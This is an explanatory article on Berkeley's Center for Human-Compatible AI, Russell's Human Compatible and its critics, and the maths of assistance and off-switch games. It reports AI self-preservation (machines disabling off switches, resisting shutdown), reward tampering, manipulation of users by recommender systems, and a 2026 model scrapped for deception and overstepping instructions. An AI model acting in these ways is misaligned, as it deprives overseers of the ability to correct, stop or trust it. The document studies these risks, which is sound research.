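# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2019, the year of Human Compatible

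## What is CHAI, and what did it report about 2019?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers study how people can keep control of AI systems, including future systems that may match or exceed human decision-making. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, founded and leads the center. CHAI announced its launch on 29 August 2016 in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It also has branches at the University of Michigan and Cornell University. In October 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book that explains the center's thinking to general readers.

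The *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) gives the center's aim as turning AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems. The idea is that a designer should be able to prove, from stated assumptions, that a system will serve people, not just observe that it has behaved well so far.

The other leading faculty at Berkeley are Anca Dragan, who studies how robots work with people, and Pieter Abbeel, who studies how robots learn. The center also includes Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh at Michigan, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and two psychologists at Princeton, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo. CHAI argues that its work has to draw on the social sciences, including psychology, because what counts as beneficial depends on what humans are like.

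### The standard model and the new model

CHAI's argument starts from the usual way of building AI, in which engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and build a system to maximize the score. Russell calls this the standard model. The machine pursues a fixed objective, and its designers assume that they have stated it completely and correctly. That assumption is safe enough in chess but much less safe on a social media platform, Russell's example in the progress report. The platform picks posts to maximize "engagement", and Russell argues that this has pushed users toward extremes, made them less civil and perhaps put political stability at risk. He cites no study for this, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a finding.

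In the new model, the machine's job is to help people get the future they prefer. It starts out unsure what they prefer, and it treats their behavior as evidence. One way to use that evidence is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's reward function from their behavior. If a driver keeps taking a slower road along the coast, for example, a system might infer that the driver cares about the view as well as the time. CHAI's main mathematical version of the new model is the assistance game, a cooperative game in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Russell expects machines of this kind to act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off. His strongest claim is that they are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

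### The documents

CHAI probably did not publish a report on 2019 alone. GovAI, an Oxford center for research on AI governance with a core team of seven researchers and nine academic publications, did publish one. CHAI's earliest public progress report seems to be the one by Russell and his staff dated 30 September 2020. It covers the center's first four years together, and most of its totals do not separate 2019 from the other years.

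The document runs to 38 pages. Russell and his staff describe the research and list 14 main outputs, with *Human Compatible* first. They then cover former students, teaching, workshops, advice to governments, contacts in China and plans. The last third is a bibliography. The list of outputs leaves out the Michigan and Cornell groups, as stated in a note at the top of the list. The bibliography includes their work, such as Halpern's papers on causality and blame and Wellman's on the manipulation of financial markets, so it gives a broader picture of CHAI than the list does.

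The dates also need checking. The list gives 2019 for a paper on how people teach robots what they want, but the bibliography places it at a symposium in 2017. The list also gives 2020 for a paper that came out at a 2019 conference. A count of CHAI's 2019 papers therefore depends on which part of the document one uses.

Later documents add little about the year. CHAI (2022) repeated the 2020 paragraph about the book word for word. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a page that recommends the center to donors, ends with a message from CHAI's leadership that mostly repeats the opening of the 2020 report. Because these documents share text, the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

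The center's news posts are a better guide to the order of events because they date from the time, though CHAI chose what to post. Early in 2019 CHAI reported that Russell had won the Feigenbaum Prize, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence awards every two years, and had spoken to the Dutch foreign ministry about the risks of autonomous weapons. In the spring it announced that Russell had received an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, which supports work in the social sciences and humanities. By the middle of the year CHAI had released a public library of code for imitation learning, which trains machines to copy demonstrated behavior. Its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also co-wrote a *WIRED* article that called for an "FDA for algorithms", after the US agency that approves drugs. *Human Compatible* reached stores in October.

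### People and money

In September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and a staff of five. It also had around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students, and many undergraduates and interns. Russell gives no headcount for 2019, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth happened that year. Attendance at the center's annual workshop is a better measure, because Russell gives it for each year. The progress report contains no budget, so the spending figures in the table come from elsewhere.

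| Year | Workshop attendance | CHAI's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | no figure |
| 2018 | 50 | $1.45 million |
| 2019 | 90 | $2 million |
| 2020 | 150 (online) | $2.15 million (planned) |

Founders Pledge puts attendance in May 2019 at 85, but the difference between the two figures is too small to matter. The workshop brings together professors, students and other researchers who want to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. CHAI chooses them largely on the recommendation of past participants. Founders Pledge estimates a cost of about $1,000 per person, which would put the 2019 workshop at less than 5% of the year's spending. Russell reports that a little over half of the 2020 participants made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That is encouraging, but CHAI had selected the participants, they were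 reporting on themselves, and Russell does not say how many answered.

Spending rose by nearly 40% between 2018 and 2019. Around the end of 2019 the center had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for a little over two years at the planned rate of spending. For comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent AI safety group also in Berkeley, spent about $6 million in 2019. CHAI's $2 million looks small for its long list of people, but the universities presumably paid much of the cost of the professors.

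CHAI got a large part of its money from one donor, Open Philanthropy, a big grant-maker on global catastrophic risks. Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant as $5,555,550 over five years. Spread evenly, that is about $1.1 million a year, more than half of what CHAI spent in 2019. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a second grant, made in November 2019, of $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. CHAI also names other sponsors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust.

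### Students, courses and the newsletter

Russell lists three graduate courses that belong to CHAI: Human-Compatible AI in spring 2016, before the center launched; Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence in fall 2018; and Foundations for Beneficial AI in spring 2020. None of them ran in 2019, but preparation for the last one took place that year. Russell taught it with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. It dealt with how a machine should decide on behalf of many people at once, a question that philosophers and economists have studied for much longer than AI researchers have.

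Students also had two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and helped select and mentor interns. According to Founders Pledge, the center usually took about seven interns a year, some of them students and others people in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety. Micah Carroll, an intern in 2019, was the first author of a paper accepted that year by NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2020 CHAI named Carroll as one of six new PhD students.

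The Alignment Newsletter probably reached more researchers than any course. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the center, wrote short summaries of new work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They began as internal emails, and the newsletter went public on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In spring 2019 Shah published a review of its first year, and later that year CHAI reported that a paid team had replaced its handful of volunteers. By September 2020 the newsletter came out in English and Mandarin and had more than 1,700 subscribers. Its team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers. Shah also wrote *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field's public work.

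Russell counts the newsletter among CHAI's effects on the AI community, but the timeline's compiler could not tell from the first announcement whether it was an official CHAI product or Shah's own.

The same question comes up with former students. Russell describes four at length, three of whom had just found posts. Shah accepted a job at the AI company DeepMind. Jaime Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton after a year at Waymo, the maker of driverless cars. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did much of the early work on assistance games, was to join MIT's faculty in fall 2021 after a year at Facebook. Russell believes that Hadfield-Menell was the first person whom a major university hired as faculty after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI and on the new model. If so, it is a sign that the subject had become respectable. The fourth, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, is a less clear case.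 Sadigh was a student in another Berkeley lab, finished in 2017 and came into contact with CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan.

### Advice to governments and the public

Russell's long list of the leaders and institutions he has advised includes the UN Secretary-General, the European Commission, the President of France, the offices of the British and Singaporean prime ministers, and much of the US defense and intelligence establishment. Most entries have no date, and none records what advice Russell gave or whether anybody followed it, so the list is evidence of access more than of influence. A few items are from 2019. For example, CHAI commented on the EU's draft checklist for trustworthy AI, and its members took part in a DeepMind workshop on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

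Much of the public work concerned autonomous weapons, although the center's main worry is losing control of AI. Russell gives two reasons for this work. If governments cannot agree to restrict machines that decide to kill people, they may find it harder to restrict other kinds of AI. And if people lose control of an AI system, it could do more damage in a world full of computer-operated weapons.

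The pages on China contain almost nothing about 2019, and every dated item in them falls in 2020: a talk at the World Peace Forum, invitations for 24 Chinese participants to the workshop, a virtual meeting with a Chinese fellowship program, and a Mandarin edition of the book planned for October. The pages' stated purpose is to help policymakers avoid an arms race that might put unsafe systems into use, and to encourage work on the new model in China.

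Founders Pledge, a nonprofit whose members promise to give away part of the proceeds when they sell their companies, recommended CHAI to donors in 2019, and its page now refers readers to the progress report for a full list of achievements. The recommendation is weaker support than it first appears, because Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former staff of Open Philanthropy, which was already funding CHAI and, as Founders Pledge discloses, had also made grants to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge also goes further than Russell does, crediting CHAI with a proof that its approach leads to systems "necessarily deferential to humans" without mentioning the conditions that Russell attaches.

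Russell's own report is partly promotional. He calls the Berkeley AI lab that houses CHAI the best public one in the world, and predicts that readers will come to see Shah's research as foundational. Facts that an outsider can check are more useful, especially CHAI's publications. CHAI sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, where reviewers had no particular reason to favor AI safety. MIRI, by contrast, had announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal by default. CHAI says it engaged with academic researchers better than many other AI safety groups did, and its publication record supports this.

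### The plans of 2020, and CHAI since then

Russell and his staff are franker in the plans at the end of the progress report than in the rest of it. They write that they are only in the first phase of making the new model practical, and that most AI researchers will not give up the standard model until they see convincing evidence that another can replace it. To produce that evidence, CHAI would have to rebuild many of the field's basic methods, such as search and planning, to work when the objective is uncertain. The staff hoped to show results in products people already use, such as recommender systems and digital assistants.

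They also name gaps in the theory. The first version of the new model assumes that people's preferences stay the same, and a machine built on that assumption might change them. Real machines are also part of the world they act in, so a machine could tamper with its own sensors to produce rewards it has not earned. And different companies may build AI systems that serve different groups of people, with unplanned results. CHAI planned to work on all of these gaps and to modestly increase its number of PhD students and interns.

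Two more progress reports followed, in April 2022 and May 2023. In the second, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) counted 32 papers by student researchers in a year and reported the center's first workshop with government funding. CHAI seems to have published no progress report since. In December 2026, the "Annual Reports" menu on CHAI's website listed only the May 2023 report and no longer included the 2020 report.

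The center is still active. CHAI's *Our People* still lists Russell, Dragan and Abbeel among the Berkeley faculty, along with newer members who work on health and inequality. In late 2025, CHAI's research news included a proposed definition of political neutrality for AI systems and a paper on machines that learn the wrong goal in training and might avoid trouble by asking a mentor for help. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 people for four days in June 2026, nearly three times the attendance of 2019. The topics still included assistance games, now alongside the safety of large language models.

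Russell has kept to the argument of 2019 as well. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell still criticizes the standard model by name. He also regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He does not believe that anyone can build such a machine.

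## What did Human Compatible argue, and how was it received?

Viking published *Human Compatible* on 8 October 2019. Russell wrote it for general readers, AI researchers, and academics in other fields whose help he thought the new model would need. The book starts from his doubt, which he still holds, that anyone can write down completely what people want. Much of it explains how AI works and answers skeptics. Rohin Shah's summary in a special issue of the Alignment Newsletter omits most of that material and rearranges the rest for readers who already knew the field, which makes it a convenient guide to the book's argument.

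### The argument

Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose habitat and survival depend on a more intelligent species. He asks whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. People have one advantage over the gorillas because they get to design the machines, but Russell worries that they are using a bad design.

That design is the standard model, which Russell also finds in fields outside AI. Statisticians minimize an expected loss, control engineers minimize a cost function, and economists design rules that maximize welfare or profit. In each case, someone sets the objective in advance and judges the method by how well it meets that objective, and the method includes no check on whether the objective is right.

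Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. His modern example is a climate-control system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, which does so by eliminating people. Somebody can fix a weak machine with a bad objective before it does much damage, but a more capable one finds more ways to reach the objective, including ways its designers never thought to forbid.

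AI researchers usually reply that people could just switch the machine off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch it if it is switched off, so staying on is a step toward the goal, and the same holds for almost any other goal. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell thinks self-preservation will appear anyway, as a subgoal of whatever goals people do build in. His reasoning is sound for a machine that plans far ahead and pursues one goal without limit, but it does not show that every advanced AI system will be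 like that.

Russell's alternative is to call a machine beneficial if its actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives, not its own. He turns this into three principles:

1. The machine has only one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

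The second principle makes the machine safer. If a machine may be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to ask questions and let a person stop it, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want.

Russell does not want people to give up on advanced AI. He estimates that machines able to do almost all human work could give everyone the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, a gain he values at $13.5 quadrillion in today's terms. He also expects commercial pressure to favor the new model because, for example, a digital assistant that schedules meetings is worth much more if it learns when its owner likes to meet. That expectation seems too optimistic, because a company has good reason to build systems that learn what customers like, but much less reason to have them put the customer's interests ahead of its own.

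### The social media example

Social media is Russell's main example of the standard model already doing harm. A system that maximizes clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the system pushes users toward the extremes, even if nobody intends this and the system isn't clever.

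He hedged the political part of the claim in the progress report, but in the 2019 article he wrote of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". He cites no study there either, and Shah's summary doesn't cite any.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on several things that Russell does not show. Extreme users would have to be more predictable than moderate ones, and the system would have to detect and exploit this difference. The system would also have to cause the change in users' views, but people with extreme views may simply look for extreme material. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without the algorithm for long enough for their views to change. Without such a comparison, the claim that these systems make users more extreme is a reasonable hypothesis, and the claim about democracy goes well beyond Russell's evidence.

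### The problems the book leaves open

Most of the difficulties Russell himself raises come from the third principle, because behavior is a poor guide to preferences. A chess player who blunders, for example, did not want to lose. Words can mislead too, since someone who asks a robot for coffee probably assumes there is a café nearby with reasonable prices. If the nearest one is a hundred miles away, the robot should come back and ask, because the request was never meant to cover that case.

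People also act as part of larger plans, which are themselves parts of other plans. Shah gives the example of writing the newsletter, which was a step in such a plan. Shah didn't weigh it against becoming a firefighter or calculate that it was the best possible use of the afternoon. A machine that treated each action as a considered choice among all possible actions would draw the wrong conclusions about people's preferences. Russell concludes that AI researchers will need psychologists and neuroscientists to help work out how preferences produce behavior.

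It is also not always clear which preferences should count. A person may fondly remember a vacation they mostly disliked at the time. Preferences also change, and a machine that can predict the change has to serve either the person's present preferences or their future ones. The machine might even cause the change, which is Russell's complaint about social media. One possible solution is for the machine to learn how people want their preferences to change. For instance, someone might welcome a change that comes from education but not one from manipulation.

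The hardest problem is that there are many people. If everyone had a machine that served only its owner, and Harriet was going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Such machines would be most useful to people who care least about others, because the machines could use plans that a considerate owner would reject. Laws might forbid the worst of these plans, but Russell expects a superintelligent machine to find loopholes, much as it would in a badly written objective.

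A machine loyal to its owner can harm other people. The opposite design gives everyone's welfare equal weight, but such a machine would leave its owner to help people in Somalia, who need help more, so nobody would buy one. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He does not claim to have a solution for either design.

Shah is less worried about the loyal machines. If everyone had one, people might go on punishing each other for antisocial behavior, and the outcome would depend on whether AI helps more with breaking norms or with catching violators. Russell has since moved some way toward impartiality. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he proposed in November that an AI system should put humanity's interests above its user's when it lacks information. That would help Ivan, but it leaves open why Harriet would buy the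 machine.

### Two goals for the book

In the progress report, Russell gave two goals for the book. The first was to improve public understanding of AI risk without sensationalism. The second was to bring safety research into the center of the field and begin "converting the AI community to a new way of thinking".

Russell has good evidence that the book drew public attention. Newspapers and magazines including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Economist* reviewed it or printed extracts, and the *Financial Times* did so four times. The *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes* gave it "best book" awards. UCLA held a day-long symposium on it, and UC San Diego planned another before the pandemic. None of this measures what readers understood, and the count of press coverage combines reviews with extracts, which Russell wrote himself.

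Russell could only partly control whether the press sensationalized his views. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* retells a story from the book in which he said at a private meeting, "strictly off the record", that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published the remark with pictures of Terminator robots.

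For the second goal, Russell cites praise from four scientists. Three have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Judea Pearl wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", Yoshua Bengio called it essential reading, and Andrew Yao credited it with opening a new direction in AI research. The fourth, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, called it the most important book he had read in quite some time.

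These endorsements mattered in 2019 because they showed that respected people outside the small AI safety community took the argument seriously. An NZ Herald profile from around the time of the book's release described Russell as "something of an outlier in the AI community" for giving such warnings. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about.

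The endorsements don't show that the AI community changed its thinking. Russell chose which ones to print, and Kahneman was not an AI researcher. Only Pearl reports changing his mind, and he did so about the danger rather than Russell's solution. A researcher can share Russell's fear of the standard model and still use it. It would be better evidence if researchers outside CHAI had begun building systems that are uncertain about their objectives, but Russell doesn't name any in his account of the book's reception.

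The new edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 2020, probably did more for the second goal. It covers the risks of the standard model and the principles of the new one, and almost 1,500 universities use the textbook. This brings the idea to students who would never read a book on AI risk, although teachers who use the textbook may not assign those pages.

Some leading researchers remain unconvinced. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Russell's university, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that such talk does real harm when it dominates public debate. Cerf writes in the introduction to the interview that alarm about AI had become the dominant view within a few weeks. If that is right, the events of 2026 did more to spread Russell's concern than any book.

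### Mitchell and Leslie on intelligence

In her 2019 *New York Times* op-ed *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to Russell's picture of intelligence. She argued that human intelligence is one integrated system, of which emotions, social judgment and even apparent biases may be necessary parts. In her view, a machine clever enough to take control of the climate would also have the common sense not to kill everyone. Its goals would develop with the rest of its mind through life in human society, and nobody could simply "insert" them.

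David Leslie (2019) made a related complaint in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, published in *Nature*. He praised the book as "a major stride in AI studies", particularly for its emphasis on ethics, but found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". In his view, Russell reduces intelligence to skill at reaching a goal, then describes machines that behave like fools, such as one that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. Leslie also thought Russell undersold what AI was already doing for disease detection and disaster relief.

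Russell had already answered this kind of objection in the article, without naming either critic. Making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to certain addresses. By the same reasoning, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. A machine may correctly predict that its plan will upset people, but it has no reason to change the plan if their feelings are not part of its objective.

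This is a good answer to Leslie. If "intelligent" seems the wrong word for the robot that cooks the cat, one can call it "capable" and the danger is the same. The answer is weaker against Mitchell, because the thesis concerns what is possible in principle and she was predicting what people will actually build. The evidence from 2026 on her prediction is mixed. Today's leading systems learn a good deal of common sense from enormous amounts of human writing, roughly as Mitchell expected, but this has not made them reliable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release, was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

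Mitchell also wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", which now looks much too slow. She doubted that a machine could combine general intelligence with a computer's speed and precision. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), the first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

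### Shah's objections and the missing breakthroughs

Shah agreed with much of the book, including the switch to the new model, but raised specific objections in the newsletter. One was that a correct objective may not be enough. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly, and training may produce a system that scores well but has learned to pursue something else. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. Because of it, a system designed around all three of Russell's principles might not follow them.

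GPT-6.1 Astra shows why this matters, though it does not settle the point. OpenAI presumably did not want a deceptive model. Training may have produced a goal that nobody specified, as Shah feared, or it may have rewarded deception by mistake, which would be an ordinary King Midas problem. Shah also doubted that anyone could build a fully correct model of how preferences lead to behavior. If a machine accepts correction, people might be able to repair the errors as they appear, but Shah was not sure that would be enough.

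The other main objection concerns how powerful AI would arrive. Russell thought that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power, and that AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs:

- understanding language and common sense;
- learning cumulatively, as human cultures do;
- discovering how to organize actions into a hierarchy, from small steps to large plans;
- managing its own thinking, by choosing what to think about next.

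Russell did not say how long these breakthroughs would take, or whether they would be enough. A reviewer in The Spectator Australia understood him to be guessing that real AI was around 80 years away. Shah thought that learning alone might produce real AI without any of these breakthroughs, and that research at OpenAI and DeepMind was based on the same belief.

So far, events have favored Shah. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) names four drivers of progress that have all kept working: training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to reason, and software that lets them act as agents. All four largely involve doing more of what already worked. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

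Russell can fairly reply that some of the breakthroughs he listed did happen. Language was first on his list, and machines now handle it well. Models that reason step by step do something like managing their own thinking, which could be a new idea or an extension of an old one. Cumulative learning is the hardest to judge. The forecast is difficult to refute because Russell never said exactly what would count as a breakthrough. But it was less useful than Shah's alternative as a guide to what researchers had to do next.

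Russell still held this view in January 2026, when he told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that reasoning models were closer to general AI than language models alone but probably still not enough. He would not say what the missing ideas were. He gave them about a 25% chance of arriving before the AI investment bubble burst, and added that their arrival would in some ways be the worse outcome, because nobody would know how to control the resulting AI.

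Russell said in an interview before India's AI summit, reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, that he had "never really bought into this scaling argument". He thinks researchers are stuck on training circuits (neural networks), when programs could express far more and learn from far less data. *Stuart Russell* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a February podcast, reports his view that people can learn from four or five examples what current AI may need billions to learn.

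That gap may well be real, but it has not stopped progress. Russell spoke of diminishing returns early in the year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the fall. He treated a burst bubble and rapid technical progress as alternatives, but the stock market also fell sharply that November, so the two may be able to happen together.

Even so, Russell now sees the danger as more urgent. In the November interview that Daily Baltic reported, he warned that within a year, models that anyone can download might be powerful enough to help people make biological weapons. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and nobody can recall the models after release, so he suggested building a security lock into the chips. He still recommended designing AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals.

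## What is an assistance game, and when does it make a machine accept being switched off?

Russell's advice to keep AI systems uncertain about their goals rests on two papers he and his Berkeley colleagues wrote in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a mathematical form to the ideas that became the three principles of *Human Compatible*. The second paper, a few months later, used that mathematical form to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The result follows from its assumptions, but critics argue that those assumptions are likely to fail in the situations where people would need the switch.

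### The parts of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any AI system. It consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants;
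- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does well by the human's own standard.

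The shared reward also fixes a flaw in the simpler plan of having a robot learn a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. If the person wants coffee every morning, a robot built that way would try to get coffee for itself, while a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for the person.

The assistance game was originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers later preferred "assistance game" because "cooperative" already has another meaning in game theory.

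### Why the human teaches

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act efficiently, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always best for the human. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

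Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would take this as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on their own choice and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

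Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The human teaches and the robot learns because both gain from it, without either having to be programmed to do so.

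Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, in which a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then collected rewards there by itself. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who chose a route to teach the robot did better on every measure across 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The demonstrators were programs, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people teach this well.

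*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds a limit on what a robot can learn by watching efficient behavior. If an action is best under both the human's true goal and another goal, seeing it cannot make the robot certain which goal is the true one, even if the human never makes mistakes. Suppose the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely, and the action is the only best one under the true goal but one of two equally good ones under the other. After seeing it, the robot should assign the true goal a probability of two-thirds. To settle the matter, the human has to choose an action that would make no sense under the other goal.

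### How the game becomes a planning problem

Games in which both players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form of a planning problem in which some facts are hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot can therefore act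 optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

The coordinator still has far too many rules to choose from. With five human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, rules at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also works when the human is not perfectly rational.

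This kind of solution assumes that the human and the robot agreed on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is "clearly infeasible in reality". In the example, nobody has told the human that one paperclip and one staple will mean "I like them about equally". Real people may use a different code or none at all, in which case the robot would misread them.

### The off-switch game

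*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced shutdown to a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human either allow the action or switch the robot off.

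A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In effect, the human gives the robot accurate information without any penalty for waiting, and this can't make its decision worse on average.

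Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 9, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot should wait even though it is 90% sure that the human will approve.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. This falls below 7 when e is above 2/11, about 18%, and the robot then does better by ignoring the switch. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 and only the robot's belief changes.

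| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 − 10e | any error at all |

A robot that is certain of what the human wants has a reason to disable the switch if it expects the human to make any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the human first sends the robot information about their preferences. If the human in that model is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

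The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make costly mistakes less often than trivial ones, with the probability of allowing the action equal to 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a more erratic human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

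The slope measures how much more likely the human is to approve as U rises. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and the robot learns nothing from the press.

They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. By the same logic, companies have a reason to build systems that sometimes overrule adults. Russell acknowledges in the 2020 progress report that economic pressure for efficiency tends to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

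Designers cannot avoid the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

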